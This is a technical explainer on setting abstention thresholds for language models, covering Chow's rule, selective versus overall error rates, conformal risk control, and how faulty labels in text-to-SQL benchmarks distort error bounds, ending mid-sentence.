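# Setting a model's abstention threshold to bound its rate of incorrect answers, for single answers and for ranked lists

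## Confidence scores, thresholds and calibration data

In selective prediction, a model gives each draft answer a confidence score and withholds the answer if the score falls below a threshold. Researchers have studied this approach, also called the "reject option", since the 1950s. More recent methods use calibration data, a sample of questions with known answers, to set a threshold that guarantees the rate of wrong answers stays below a level the user chooses. This guarantee is easier to state for a single answer, such as a date or a diagnosis, than for a ranked list, such as a page of search results, where some items may be good and others bad.

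The case for declining is that a wrong answer in a confident tone does more harm than "I don't know." It gives the customer no reason to ask somebody else, and the customer may act on it.

Language models vary a great deal in how readily they decline. Jackson, Keating and colleagues (2025), in *AA-Omniscience*, introduced a test of this, with factual questions from fields such as law, health and software engineering that are hard enough to need an expert. The model has no search tools, and its instructions are to answer only if it is confident, since no answer is better than a wrong one. The testing firm behind the benchmark, Artificial Analysis, then takes the questions that a model failed to answer correctly and works out how often it gave a wrong answer to them. The firm calls the result the hallucination rate, which Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience v1.1* defines as

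$$\frac{\text{incorrect}}{\text{incorrect} + \text{partially correct} + \text{not attempted}}.$$

In plain words, it is a rate of guessing. *OpenAI has the #2 model in the Intelligence Index* (Artificial Analysis, November 2026) put it at 59% for OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra at maximum effort. *Gemini 4 Carbon is the new #1* (Artificial Analysis, October 2026) put it at 4% for Google's Gemini 4 Argon and 50% for Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5. The figures are comparable because they all come from the same revision of the question set, for which Artificial Analysis (2026) dropped questions that had become too easy and repaired ambiguous ones.

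The gap suggests that an instruction to answer only when confident does not bound the error rate. Lack of knowledge does not explain it, since GPT-6.2 Astra came second among all models in the share of questions it answered correctly, while Gemini 4 Argon answered 48% correctly. Each model in effect has its own confidence cut-off, which the user can neither read nor change. The methods in this field put the cut-off outside the model, where the user can read and change it.

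### Scores, thresholds and the answer rate

Suppose an insurance company has a language model draft replies to customers' questions about their policies. A customer asks whether a policy covers a rental car abroad, and the model drafts "Yes, for up to 30 days". The system gives the draft a *confidence score* of 0.93. A higher score means that the system rates the draft as more likely to be correct. The company has set a *threshold*, written λ, of 0.8, so the customer gets the reply. The draft for another customer's question scores only 0.61, so the system makes an *abstention* and tells that customer that a member of staff will be in touch. In symbols, the system answers question $x$ when $s(x) \ge \lambda$ and abstains otherwise, where $s(x)$ is the score of the draft answer.

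The *answer rate*, which many papers call coverage, is the share of questions that the system answers. If 400 of a week's 1,000 questions clear the threshold, the answer rate is 40%. Gemini 4 Argon's results are an example of caution on hard questions. It answered 48% correctly and gave wrong answers to 4% of the remaining 52%, so its answer rate was about one half, or a little more if some answers were partially correct.

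A language model writes its output one token (a word or a piece of a word) at a time and computes a probability for each token. The simplest confidence score combines the probabilities of the tokens in the answer, for instance by multiplying them or averaging their logarithms. But this score measures the probability of a particular wording. Probability is split between "Yes, for up to 30 days" and "Yes, up to a month", although they tell the customer much the same thing.

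Measuring agreement among repeated samples avoids this problem. The system prompts the model with the same question ten times, with some randomness in the output, and groups the answers by meaning. If eight of the ten agree, the score is 0.8. This takes ten times the computation, and it fails when the model makes the same mistake every time. Stated confidence takes less computation. The system prompts the model to rate its confidence from 0 to 100 and uses the number in the reply.

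None of these numbers is guaranteed to equal the probability that the answer is correct. The earliest theory of the reject option assumed that this probability was known.

### Chow's rule

The *loss* measures the error on one example, usually as a number between 0 and 1. For a question with one right answer, the loss is 0 if the answer is right and 1 if it is wrong. For a summary that makes ten claims, three of them false, a reasonable loss is 0.3. The *risk* is the expected value of the loss, meaning the average over an unlimited supply of questions of the same kind. Nobody can observe the risk directly. A model that gets 30 of 100 test questions wrong has an average loss of 0.30 on that test, but its risk may be 0.27 or 0.34.

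C. K. Chow, an engineer who worked on machines that read printed characters, studied the reject option in 1957 and again in a 1970 paper, *On Optimum Recognition Error and Reject Tradeoff*. A character reader that cannot make out a smudged letter can pass it to a human operator. That takes time, but a misread letter may do more damage. Chow put a fixed cost on each outcome. Let a right answer cost 0, a wrong answer cost 1, and a rejection cost $c$, somewhere between the two. If the machine's best guess is correct with probability $p$, then answering has an expected cost of $1-p$ and rejecting has a cost of $c$. The best policy follows at once: answer when

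$$1 - p < c,$$

that is, when the chance of error is below the cost of rejection. If a wrong reply costs the insurance company 100 pounds on average and a reply by staff costs 15, then $c$ is 0.15, and the system should answer whenever the chance of error is under 15%. No other rule achieves a lower error rate with the same number of rejections.

Chow also derived the tradeoff between errors and rejections. If the company tightens the rule slightly, it stops answering borderline questions, whose chance of error is about $c$. At $c = 0.15$, declining 100 more questions avoids about 15 errors but withholds about 85 correct answers. At $c = 0.02$, it avoids about 2 errors but withholds about 98 correct answers. The stricter the rule already is, the more correct answers the company withholds for each additional error it avoids.

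The rule also explains why benchmarks reward guessing. Most tests of language models count only correct answers, so a wrong answer and a blank score the same. In Chow's terms $c$ is then 1, and a model should always answer, however small its chance of being right. Jackson and colleagues blame such tests for part of the guessing they found. Their own headline score adds one point for a correct answer, subtracts one for an incorrect answer and gives zero for an abstention. The expected gain from answering is $p - (1-p) = 2p - 1$, which is positive when $p$ exceeds one half. This is Chow's rule with $c$ equal to 0.5. It is stricter than counting only correct answers, but a model that is 60% sure should still answer, and few insurers would accept a 40% chance of error on questions about cover.

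### When the probabilities are unknown

Chow's rule is hard to apply in practice for two reasons. The first is that it requires the costs of an error and an abstention. In *Selective Classification for Deep Neural Networks*, Geifman and El-Yaniv (2017) observe that earlier work on neural networks with a reject option required the user to specify these costs, which nobody can do in many applications. Their example is a self-driving system that hands control back to the driver, where it is hard to say what an unnecessary handover costs relative to a crash. They prefer to let the user set the highest acceptable risk, called the *target level* and written α, and then have the system answer as many questions as that level allows. An insurer may find it hard to put a cost on a wrong reply but still know that it will tolerate no more than one in ten.

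The second obstacle is more serious, since Chow's rule requires the true value of $p$ for every question. Suppose the company uses a confidence score as $p$, but drafts with a score of 0.9 are correct only 70% of the time. With $c$ at 0.15, the rule sends such a draft because its apparent chance of error, 10%, is below 15%. The true chance of error is 30%, twice the level at which the company should have declined, and nothing in the calculation reveals the mistake.

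One response is to correct the scores so that drafts with a score of 0.9 are right nine times in ten. Statisticians call such scores calibrated. But the correction is estimated from a limited sample, so it has errors too, and a user who wants a guarantee needs some way to allow for them.

The later methods drop the requirement. Geifman and El-Yaniv assume nothing about the score in their proof. They use it only to rank questions, and only the ranking affects which questions get an answer. If the company squared every score, 0.9 would become 0.81 and 0.8 would become 0.64, but if it squared the threshold too, the model would still answer the same questions. A badly overconfident model can therefore have a useful score, provided its wrong answers tend to score lower than its right ones.

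The guarantee holds even if the confidence scores are uninformative. *A Gentle Introduction to Conformal Prediction and Distribution-Free Uncertainty Quantification* (Angelopoulos and Bates, 2022) makes this point about conformal prediction, a related technique in which a system returns a set of possible answers that contains the right one with a chosen probability. If the scores are random noise, the sets still meet that guarantee, but they are so large and arbitrary that they are useless. If the scores used for abstention are noise, the questions above the threshold are a random selection, and the model gets them wrong as often as it does questions overall. It can then reduce the number of wrong answers only by answering fewer questions.

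The choice of confidence score can greatly change the error rate at a given answer rate. Geifman and El-Yaniv compared two scores for the same trained image classifier on ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs. The first score was the classifier's highest output value, the counterpart of token probability. For the second, they ran the classifier several times with random parts of its last layer switched off and measured how much the output varied, which is similar to measuring agreement among samples. When the classifier answered for 60% of the images, about 10% of its answers were wrong with the first score and more than 20% with the second. On two collections of smaller images, the scores performed almost identically, so a ranking of scores on one task is weak evidence about their ranking on another.

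### The calibration set

If the score does not show how often the system errs, the user has to estimate this from data. A *calibration set* is a collection of labelled examples, not used in training, from which the user chooses the threshold. Despite the name, it can also work with scores that are not calibrated. For the insurer, it might be a few hundred past questions for which experienced staff have written down the right answer. The examples must be new to the model because a model can do far better on questions it trained on, so a threshold that looked safe on those could be much too low for fresh ones. Angelopoulos and Bates call about 500 examples a moderate number.

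The calibration questions also have to resemble the ones that come later. The usual formal requirement is that the data be *exchangeable*, meaning that their joint distribution does not depend on their order. In a well-shuffled deck, for example, every order of the cards is equally likely. The cards are not independent, since an ace on top makes each later card less likely to be an ace, but they are exchangeable. Geifman and El-Yaniv make the stronger assumption that the data are drawn independently from one fixed population, as do Angelopoulos and Bates. Such draws are always exchangeable.

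For the insurer, exchangeability means that the next customer's question could be swapped with any calibration question without anyone being able to tell. It would fail if staff had picked only well-phrased questions for the calibration set, or if a flood led many customers to ask about water damage, which the set hardly covers. Such a difference between the calibration data and the data in use is called a distribution shift, and it can void the guarantee.

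Suppose 199 calibration questions and one new question are exchangeable, and all 200 are ranked by confidence score. If no two scores are equal, the new question is equally likely to have any of the 200 ranks, so the chance that it has the lowest score is exactly 1 in 200. This holds for any model and any distribution of scores, and it doesn't require the number of calibration questions to be large.

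Suppose the insurer's calibration set has 199 questions. The model drafts an answer to each question, the system scores each draft, and staff mark every draft right or wrong. This includes the low-scoring drafts, because the system might give those answers at a lower threshold. At one threshold, the system answers 80 of the questions and abstains on the other 119, an answer rate of about 40%. Of the 80 answers, 71 are right and 9 are wrong.

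The company wants to know how this threshold will perform on questions from future customers. The 9 wrong answers are partly a matter of luck, since another 199 questions from the same stream of customers could easily have produced 6 or 12 with the same model and threshold. If the company tries many thresholds on these questions and keeps the one with the best count, it will tend to pick one whose count was good partly by luck.

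## What counts as an incorrect answer, and out of which total

The insurer counted 9 wrong answers at the threshold it tried, which is 4.5% of all 199 calibration questions but 11.25% of the 80 questions that the system answered. If the company has promised an error rate of at most 5%, only the first figure meets it. Research papers call both figures "risk".

Let $L$ be the loss on a question and let $S$ be 1 if the system answers and 0 if it abstains. The *overall error rate* is

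$$E[L \cdot S],$$

where $E$ stands for the expected value. An abstention adds nothing to it. The *selective error rate* is

$$\frac{E[L \cdot S]}{E[S]}.$$

Since $E[S]$ is the answer rate, the selective error rate is the overall error rate divided by the answer rate. For the insurer, 4.5% divided by about 40% gives 11.25%.

The gap between the two rates therefore depends on how often the system abstains. In *Pause and Reflect*, Gu, Partovi Nia and colleagues (2026) bounded the overall rate, which they call the confident-error rate, for models that solve a problem several times and take a weighted vote. On GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, their system abstained on fewer than 5% of problems and got 90.1% of its answers right. Its selective error rate was therefore 9.9% and its overall error rate was between 9.4% and 9.9%, so the choice of total hardly matters here. At the insurer's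 answer rate of 40%, the selective rate is two and a half times the overall rate.

AA-Omniscience calculates its hallucination rate out of another total, the questions that the model failed to answer correctly. If none of Gemini 4 Argon's answers were partially correct, its hallucination rate of 4% means that about 2% of all questions got a wrong answer and about 4% of its answers were wrong. Most of a model's answers can be correct even if its hallucination rate is 59%.

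### How the two rates move with the threshold

Raising the threshold can only turn answers into abstentions. For each question, $L \cdot S$ therefore either stays the same or drops to zero, so the overall error rate can never rise. For this reason, $L \cdot S$ is called a monotone loss.

The selective error rate has no such property, because a higher threshold removes right answers from the total as well as wrong ones. For example, suppose five draft replies have scores of 0.95, 0.90, 0.80, 0.70 and 0.60, and only the first and last are wrong. The top-scored reply might repeat a clause that the company dropped last year, which the model has seen many times and reproduces with high confidence.

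| Threshold | Answers given | Wrong answers | Overall error rate | Selective error rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.50 | 5 | 2 | 40% | 40% |
| 0.65 | 4 | 1 | 20% | 25% |
| 0.75 | 3 | 1 | 20% | 33% |
| 0.85 | 2 | 1 | 20% | 50% |
| 0.92 | 1 | 1 | 20% | 100% |
| 0.99 | 0 | 0 | 0% | undefined |

A company that raised the threshold from 0.65 to 0.92 to be safer would send only one reply, and that reply would be wrong.

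Gu and colleagues show that abstention lowers the selective error rate below the model's base error rate exactly when right answers are more likely than wrong ones to clear the threshold. At 0.65, all three right replies and one of the two wrong ones clear it, so the error rate falls from 40% to 25%. At 0.85, only one right reply and one wrong reply clear it, so the error rate is 50%, higher than if the system had answered everything. For each further rise in the threshold to help, wrong answers must also drop out faster than right ones at that point in the ranking. Moving from 0.65 to 0.75 doesn't help because it removes only a right reply.

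The last row of the table is a system that always abstains. Its overall error rate is zero, so it meets any bound on that rate. Its selective error rate is zero divided by zero, which papers handle in different ways. Wang, Aniri and colleagues (2025), in *LEC*, call the guarantee vacuous in this case. Lee, Jung and Park (2025), in *Online Conformal Abstention Under Adversarial Bandit Feedback*, set the rate equal to the target level by convention, so a system that always abstains counts as just meeting its target.

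### Rewriting the ratio as an average

A ratio of two expected values is awkward to bound, because the threshold changes the numerator and the denominator together. Wang and colleagues get rid of the ratio with a line of algebra. As long as the system sometimes answers, $E[S]$ is positive, and multiplying both sides by it shows that

$$\frac{E[L \cdot S]}{E[S]} \le \alpha \quad \text{exactly when} \quad E[(L-\alpha) \cdot S] \le 0.$$

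With a target level of 10%, the quantity $(L-\alpha) \cdot S$ is 0.9 for a wrong answer, -0.1 for a right answer and 0 for an abstention, so it takes nine right answers to offset one wrong one. The insurer's 9 wrong answers add 8.1 to the sum and its 71 right answers subtract 7.1. The total is 1, which is above zero, so the threshold misses the 10% target.

The number of errors on the calibration set is partly luck, so Wang and colleagues require a surplus of at least 1 rather than just breaking even. They then choose the threshold that lets through the most answers. With 80 answers and a 10% target, the insurer could have at most 7 wrong answers (8.75%). Even with no errors, it would need at least ten answers to reach that surplus.

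They present this rule as a guarantee for any confidence score, but their proof has a gap. It treats the new question as if it had helped choose the threshold in the same way as the calibration questions, but only the calibration questions were used. For example, suppose a model is wrong on 15% of questions and its scores are pure noise. At every threshold, 15% of its answers are wrong, so it can meet a 10% target only by abstaining on every question. But in about one calibration set in five, the ten highest-scored answers are all right ($0.85^{10} \approx 0.20$). The account then shows a surplus of 1, so the system starts answering, and 15% of its answers are wrong.

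The rule worked well in practice when the scores were informative. Wang and colleagues tested it with eight language models on two question-answering benchmarks, averaging the results over 500 random splits of the data into calibration and test halves. The error rate among answers was 4.97% for one model against a target of 5%, and 9.87% for another against a target of 10%.

Angelopoulos (2026), in *Conformal Risk Control for Non-Monotonic Losses*, studies the same rewriting and adds the missing correction. The account entry is not a monotone loss, since raising the threshold past a right answer forfeits the 0.1 it had earned. Proofs for monotone losses therefore do not carry over. For the plain rule that takes the lowest threshold at which the account breaks even, Angelopoulos shows that the expected entry for a new question can exceed zero by at most

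$$\frac{2\max(\alpha, 1-\alpha)\,E[K]}{n+1},$$

where $n$ is the number of calibration questions and $K$ is the largest number of places by which the cut-off moves in the ranking when someone deletes a single question. With a 10% target, 199 calibration questions and an average $K$ of 3, the excess is at most 0.027. Dividing by an answer rate of 40% turns this into almost 7 percentage points of selective error, which is a lot to add to a target of 10%. $K$ tends to be small when the scores rank answers well, and it can be large when they are noise. *Conformal Risk Control under Non-Monotone Losses* (2026) takes a different route to a similar result. For a fixed list of candidate thresholds, the excess grows only with the logarithm of the number of candidates and shrinks as the calibration set grows, but no analysis can remove it without further assumptions.

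Another option, used in *Conformal Selective Prediction with General Risk Control* (Bai and Jin, 2026), is to bound the expected share of wrong answers among those given in a batch of new questions. A batch with no answers counts as zero. This is an average of ratios, while the selective error rate is a ratio of averages. The two are nearly equal for large batches, but they can differ widely. Suppose a model's answers are always wrong, and the system abstains all week in 95 weeks out of 100. The average weekly share of wrong answers is 5%, yet every customer who gets an answer gets a wrong one. *Conformal Alignment* (2024) points out that no method can control the ratio of averages when every answer is wrong, because giving even one answer makes it 100%. The average of ratios can still be controlled in that case, because each week without answers counts as zero and lowers the average.

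The method of Bai and Jin rests on a device called an e-value. From the calibration data, the system computes for each new question a number $e$ that is never negative and satisfies $E[L \cdot e] \le 1$. A high value is evidence that the answer is safe. To bound the overall error rate, the system answers when $e \ge 1/\alpha$. Then $S$ is never larger than $\alpha e$, so

$$E[L \cdot S] \le \alpha\,E[L \cdot e] \le \alpha.$$

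To bound the batch average for $m$ questions, the system answers $k$ of them only if each has an e-value of at least $m/(\alpha k)$. Each answered question then adds $L/k$ to the share of wrong answers, and $L/k$ is at most $\alpha L e/m$. The sum of these terms over all $m$ questions has an expected value of at most $\alpha$. The method requires only exchangeable data and also works for graded losses, such as the cost of following up a failed drug candidate.

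### Which rate to bound

The selective error rate is the relevant figure for a customer deciding how far to trust the reply "Yes, for up to 30 days". The 119 questions that went to staff don't make that reply more reliable. The selective error rate is also the relevant figure for a doctor reading an AI-written radiology report.

The company's claims department is concerned instead with the number of wrong replies. If 10,000 questions arrive each week and the overall error rate is 4.5%, it should expect about 450 wrong replies, each of which may lead to a complaint or a payment. Bai and Jin recommend the overall rate when there is a fixed budget for harm of this kind. They also warn that a system can stay within budget by answering only a few questions, even if it gets many of them wrong. For example, a system that answers 5% of questions and gets them all wrong has an overall error rate of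 5%.

Limiting either rate does not require the company to answer any questions. *Certify or Refuse* (Liu, Qiao and colleagues, 2026) argues that operators usually want to guarantee both a minimum answer rate and a maximum share of wrong answers. Without the minimum, a system could be safe but useless because it answers too few questions. For some combinations of model, data and target, no threshold meets both requirements, and the certification procedure should refuse to certify any.

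The insurer could sensibly bound the selective error rate for its customers' sake and publish the answer rate beside it. Anyone can then multiply the two to get the overall error rate. Without the answer rate, a reader can't tell whether a 5% bound on the overall error rate is good.

### Who decides that an answer is wrong

All of these formulas assume $L$ is known, so a person or an automated grader has to mark each draft answer in the calibration set right or wrong.

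The simplest criterion is exact match with a reference answer. It works for multiple-choice questions but fails for free text. If the reference is "Yes, for up to 30 days", the reply "Yes, up to a month" counts as an error. *Selective Generation for Controllable Language Models* (2023) reports that exact match produces thresholds too strict to be of much use for generated text, because many correct answers in the calibration set are marked wrong.

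Looser criteria compare meanings. By default, Wang and colleagues converted the two answers into numerical representations and accepted the model's answer if their similarity was at least 0.6. They also tried two-way entailment, in which a classifier has to find that each answer implies the other, and a language model as judge, which graded answers as correct, partial or incorrect. The similarity test can accept "Yes, for up to 90 days" when the right answer is "Yes, for up to 30 days", and a customer who relied on that answer for two months would be uninsured for the second. Two-way entailment can reject a right answer that adds a helpful detail. With a judge, someone has to decide whether "partial" counts as correct. In systems already in use, users can also provide labels by clicking a thumbs-up or thumbs-down.

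Wang and colleagues remark that the choice of criterion does not affect the statistical validity of their method. This is right in a narrow sense, since the mathematics holds for any rule that assigns 0 or 1, but it also means that the mathematics cannot be used to detect a bad rule. A criterion that is too strict makes the system withhold good answers, while one that is too lenient leaves uncounted errors in the replies.

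### Execution labels for database queries

Computer code seems to avoid these problems, because one can run it and check the result. Liu, Qiao and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Certified Against Which Oracle?* for text-to-SQL systems, which translate plain-language questions into queries in the database language SQL. A wrong query still returns a neat table of results, so the user sees no sign of the error.

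An answer is usually labelled correct if the model's query and a reference query return the same results on the one database that a benchmark provides for each schema (layout of tables and columns). This label is lenient because different queries can return the same results on one database. For example, a query for claims above 500 pounds and a query for claims of at least 500 pounds return the same rows if no claim is for exactly 500. A stricter label requires the results to match on a test suite of 24 to 59 additional databases per schema, which researchers built to expose such differences. In a pilot, Liu and colleagues found 688 pairs of different questions whose reference queries gave identical results on the provided database, but only 3 of those pairs matched on the whole suite.

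Their main experiment used the 508 questions of Spider-Realistic, a benchmark with 19 schemas, and four models that specialise in SQL. Each model wrote 50 queries per question. The system grouped the queries that returned the same results and answered with a query from the largest group. Its confidence score was that group's share of the 50 queries, excluding the few that would not parse. The researchers set a target of 10% for the overall error rate and chose a threshold by conformal risk control, which bounds the expected loss on the next question. They set the threshold on half the questions and measured errors on the other half, over 200 random divisions and three rounds of sampling. They registered this analysis before generating the data.

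The systems gave wrong answers to between 9.5% and 10.0% of questions, as intended, when judged by the shipped databases, which had also supplied the calibration labels. When judged by the test suite, the same systems at the same thresholds gave wrong answers to 13% of questions for one model and 18% to 20% for the other three. Five other confidence scores, including two that use only token probabilities and never run a query, gave much the same result, so changing the score did not make up for the faulty labels.

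When the researchers used the test suite for both the grouping and the labels, the error rate by that standard returned to about 10%, but the answer rate fell by 14 to 17 percentage points for three of the models and by 5 points for the fourth.

The stricter label is not always the true one, because many of the answers that failed the test suite were not wrong. Liu and colleagues had an AI reviewer, OpenAI's Codex, examine all 2,779 failed answers. The reviewer judged only 35% of them to be real errors. It attributed 32% to suspected faults in the benchmark's own reference query, 26% to ambiguous questions, and most of the rest to unrealistic data in the extra databases. For example, one question asks for the phone number of a student named Timmothy Ward. The model found the number, but its answer failed because the reference query returns an empty table. That query searches for the name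 in lower case, while the database stores it with capitals.

Two human experts later checked reference queries without knowing which ones the AI reviewer had flagged. They found faults in 55% of the flagged queries and in 20% of a comparison group that the reviewer had examined but not flagged. From this audit, the researchers estimate that about one in six of the benchmark's reference queries is faulty.

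Correcting only the failed answers would make the error rate look far too low, because such a correction can only remove errors from the count. When the AI reviewer's verdicts replaced the failures, the error rate of one model, Kwai-32B, fell to 4.8%, less than half the target, but nobody had yet checked the answers that passed.

So two other SQL experts judged all 1,028 distinct answers from two of the models in one round of sampling. They had to run each query, and they didn't see the reference query or any earlier label. They agreed on whether an answer was right in 97.9% of cases. They found errors in 15% to 18% of the answers that had passed the test suite, and in only about 37% of those that had failed. The table gives the resulting overall error rates for thresholds set on the shipped databases with a target of 10%.

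| Source of the verdicts | XiYan-32B | Kwai-32B |
|---|---|---|
| Shipped database | 9.89% | 9.84% |
| Test suite | 12.96% | 20.25% |
| Two SQL experts | 19.99% | 17.21% |

By the experts' standard, the error rate was about twice the target for one model and 1.7 times the target for the other. The test suite is strictly harder to pass than the shipped database, yet it underestimated the error rate for XiYan-32B and overestimated it for Kwai-32B. A stricter label therefore doesn't guarantee a cautious estimate. These are overall rates, so the share of wrong answers among those users would see is even higher.

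The error rate based on the experts' judgments was higher than the reported rate for both models under all nine ways of handling questions the experts found ambiguous. The gap was 9 to 12 points for XiYan-32B and 6 to 8 points for Kwai-32B. It appeared for both models every time, but its size may well be smaller elsewhere, because the comparison covers only two models on one benchmark with an unusual number of faulty reference queries. The comparison was also not part of the registered plan.

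Labels also distort comparisons between confidence scores. Liu and colleagues computed a new score by grouping queries by their results on the test suite instead of the shipped database. When correctness was also judged with the test suite, the new score looked much better at ranking right answers above wrong ones. It improved by 9.2 points for Kwai-32B and 8.3 for XiYan-32B, on a scale where 50 is chance and 100 is perfect. When experts judged correctness, the improvements were 7.0 and 1.5 points, and the 1.5 could easily be luck. A developer who chooses a score by testing it on the same databases used to compute it may be measuring agreement with those databases.

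### Adding the labelling error to the bound

A 10% bound on labelled errors must be corrected to give a bound on true errors. The true overall error rate equals the labelled rate, plus the share of all questions with a wrong answer marked right, minus the share with a right answer marked wrong.

The correction can be positive or negative. Liu and colleagues cite earlier work in which a certain kind of random labelling noise leaves such bounds valid but makes them more conservative. When most answers are right, most of a careless labeller's mistakes are right answers marked wrong. Lenient criteria systematically count wrong answers as right, so a larger calibration set makes the estimate more precise but does not remove the bias.

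The insurer can estimate the correction by having senior staff recheck the answers its system would have sent. The recheck needs to cover both the answers marked right and those marked wrong. If 4 of the 71 "right" answers turn out to be wrong and 1 of the 9 "wrong" answers turns out to be right, the true number of wrong answers is 12. The overall error rate rises from 4.5% to 6.0%, and the selective error rate from 11.25% to 15%. The three extra errors raise the selective rate more because it is calculated over 80 answers instead of 199 questions. If staff recheck only a sample, the correction is an estimate and needs its own margin.

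## Bounding the error on average

The insurer has counted the wrong answers on its 199 calibration questions and wants to use that count to bound the chance of answering the next customer's question incorrectly. Conformal risk control provides this kind of bound on the expected value of any monotone loss. *Conformal Risk Control* (Angelopoulos, Bates and colleagues, 2022) introduced the method as a generalisation of conformal prediction. The calculation can be done by hand.

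### Choosing the threshold

For each candidate threshold λ, the company computes the mean loss on the calibration set, written $\hat R(\lambda)$. For the overall error rate, this is the number of wrong answers that the system would have sent, divided by 199. The company then takes the least cautious threshold that satisfies

$$\frac{n}{n+1}\,\hat R(\lambda) + \frac{B}{n+1} \le \alpha,$$

where $n$ is the number of calibration questions and $B$ is the largest possible loss. The second term has the same effect as adding one imaginary question on which the system does as badly as it possibly can. When each answer is simply right or wrong, $B$ is 1, and the left side becomes the number of wrong answers plus one, divided by 200.

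Suppose the target level is 5% and the company's counts are as follows.

| Threshold | Wrong answers sent | Mean loss | With the imaginary question |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.70 | 14 | 7.04% | 7.5% |
| 0.79 | 10 | 5.03% | 5.5% |
| 0.80 | 9 | 4.52% | 5.0% |
| 0.90 | 4 | 2.01% | 2.5% |

The company picks 0.80. At this threshold, 9 wrong drafts pass, and (9 + 1)/200 is exactly 0.05, so a tenth would break the limit. The threshold lies just above the tenth-highest score among the wrong drafts. The number of right drafts above or below it doesn't affect the choice.

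The correction for the imaginary question is small. For a 5% target, the plain average and the corrected rule both allow 9 errors in 199 questions. With 200 questions, the plain average allows 10 and the corrected rule still allows 9. The correction matters more for small calibration sets. Even if the system made no errors, the left side would still be $1/(n+1)$, so the company needs at least 19 questions for a 5% target and 99 for a 1% target. With fewer, no threshold qualifies, and the method falls back on abstaining on everything.

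### Why the bound holds

The proof starts from the assumption that the company already knows the right answer to the next customer's question and has added that question and its answer to the calibration set, for a total of 200 questions.

Let λ* be the least cautious threshold at which the system sends at most 10 wrong answers on these 200 questions. The order of the questions does not affect λ*. If the questions are exchangeable, the new one is equally likely to be any of the 200, so the chance that it is one of the 10 or fewer with a wrong answer is at most 10/200, or 5%.

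The company cannot compute λ*, because it does not know the right answer to the new question. But its threshold, 0.80, lets through only 9 wrong answers on the calibration set. The new question can add at most one more, a bound that requires the loss to have a known maximum. The total is therefore at most 10, so 0.80 satisfies the condition that defines λ*. Since λ* is the least cautious threshold that does so, 0.80 is at least as cautious as λ*.

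Finally, the loss is monotone, so the more cautious threshold cannot do worse on the new question. If the chance of a wrong answer is at most 5% at λ*, it is at most 5% at 0.80 too. For a general loss $L_{n+1}$ on the new case and a chosen threshold $\hat\lambda$, the argument gives

$$E[L_{n+1}(\hat\lambda)] \le E[L_{n+1}(\lambda^*)] \le \alpha.$$

This last step is the one missing from the proof of Wang and colleagues, because the quantity they bound is not monotone.

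The theorem also requires the most cautious setting to have a loss of at most α on every example, which abstention satisfies because its loss is zero. The company must fix the model, the confidence score and the grading rule before it looks at the calibration set. The bound must also hold at the chosen threshold itself. If the tenth-highest score among the wrong drafts is 0.79, every threshold above 0.79 satisfies the condition, but at a threshold of exactly 0.79, a system that answers when its confidence equals the threshold sends the tenth error. Gu and colleagues avoid this by letting their system answer only when its confidence is strictly above the threshold.

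A poor model or confidence score costs the company answers but does not break the bound.

### How close the error comes to the target

A method that always abstained would satisfy the theorem too, so it is worth knowing how much caution the rule adds. Angelopoulos and colleagues prove that, under further conditions, the expected loss is at least

$$\alpha - \frac{2B}{n+1},$$

which for the insurer is 4%. The losses must be independent draws from one population, and they must never be negative. The chance that a loss jumps at any threshold named in advance must also be zero. For abstention, this means that the scores of wrong drafts vary continuously instead of bunching at a few values. The model must also have enough errors to begin with. If it is wrong on only 1% of questions when it answers everything, no threshold can bring its error rate up to 4%.

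This lower bound is the best possible for monotone losses in general, because the expected loss can fall short of the target by almost the full $2B/(n+1)$. The insurer's rule has an expected error rate of exactly 5% if no two wrong drafts have the same score and the 200 questions always include at least 10 wrong drafts. Under those conditions, the new question gets a wrong answer exactly when its draft is among the ten highest-scoring wrong ones, and the chance of that is 10 in 200.

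Angelopoulos and colleagues tested the method on four tasks in which the system returns a set of items. Returning more items is the more cautious choice in these tasks, because a larger set misses less. They repeated each test over 1,000 random splits of the data into calibration and test examples.

| Task | Loss | Calibration examples | Target | Mean loss | Standard deviation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
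| Outlining gut polyps in medical images | Share of polyp pixels missed | 1,000 | 0.10 | 0.0987 | 0.0114 |
| Listing the objects in a photograph | Share of object types missed | 4,000 | 0.10 | 0.0996 | 0.0052 |
| Placing an image in a tree of categories | Distance from the true category | 30,000 | 0.05 | 0.0499 | 0.0011 |
| Answering factual questions | Mismatch between the best returned answer and the reference | 2,500 | 0.30 | 0.2996 | 0.0150 |

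All four means are just below the target. For the polyps, the lower bound is 0.1 − 2/1,001, or about 0.098, so the mean of 0.0987 lies between the two bounds.

### What the average covers

The expected value in the theorem averages over the random draws of both the calibration set and the next question. If an insurer repeated the procedure many times, each time with 199 fresh calibration questions, a new threshold and one new customer, it would send a wrong answer at most 5% of the time.

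A real insurer draws only one calibration set, sets one threshold and uses it for months, and that threshold may have a true error rate above 5%. In the polyp experiment, the loss had a mean of 0.0987 and a standard deviation of 0.0114 across the divisions. If the losses were normally distributed, about 45% of the divisions would exceed the target of 0.1 and about one in six would exceed 0.11. The true loss varied less than this, because some of the variation comes from measuring each result on only 781 test images.

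If the insurer's questions are independent and the conditions for an expected error rate of exactly 5% hold, about 46% of calibration sets would give a threshold whose true error rate is above 5%. A company that wants assurance about the one threshold it deploys needs a different kind of bound, with a larger safety margin.

The guarantee also averages over easy and hard questions, so the error rate on hard ones can exceed the bound. Suppose 80% of the insurer's questions concern cars and 20% concern floods. An overall error rate of 5% could then mean 3% on car questions and 13% on flood questions. Marcondes e Resende, Graziadei and colleagues (2026) saw this pattern in *ReCIRC* when they grouped polyp images by difficulty. With a single threshold for all images, the average share of missed pixels met the 10% target, but the share rose sharply on the hardest images.

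Their remedy gives each input its own threshold. On separate data, they train a second model to predict how the loss on a given input falls as the threshold becomes more cautious. They then use conformal risk control to choose a single level of predicted loss for all inputs, so a hard image gets a more cautious threshold than an easy one. If the second model is poor, hard inputs may still have higher losses than easy ones, but the average guarantee still holds because the loss is monotone in the one number the method calibrates. In all three simulated and five real settings, the worst-off group's average risk was lowest with this method. The method does not guarantee 5% for each individual question. For prediction sets, no method can give a guarantee for each input from a finite sample without either making assumptions about the data or sometimes returning trivially large sets.

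### Losses that are not monotone

Without monotonicity the method can fail badly. The counterexample that Angelopoulos and colleagues gave in 2022 has a long row of settings. At every setting except the last, each example has a loss of 1 with probability $p$, independently of what happens at the other settings. At the last setting the loss is always 0. All the settings before the last are equally bad, but if there are enough of them, one will look good on the calibration set by luck, and the rule will choose it. With $N$ bad settings, the expected loss on the next example is

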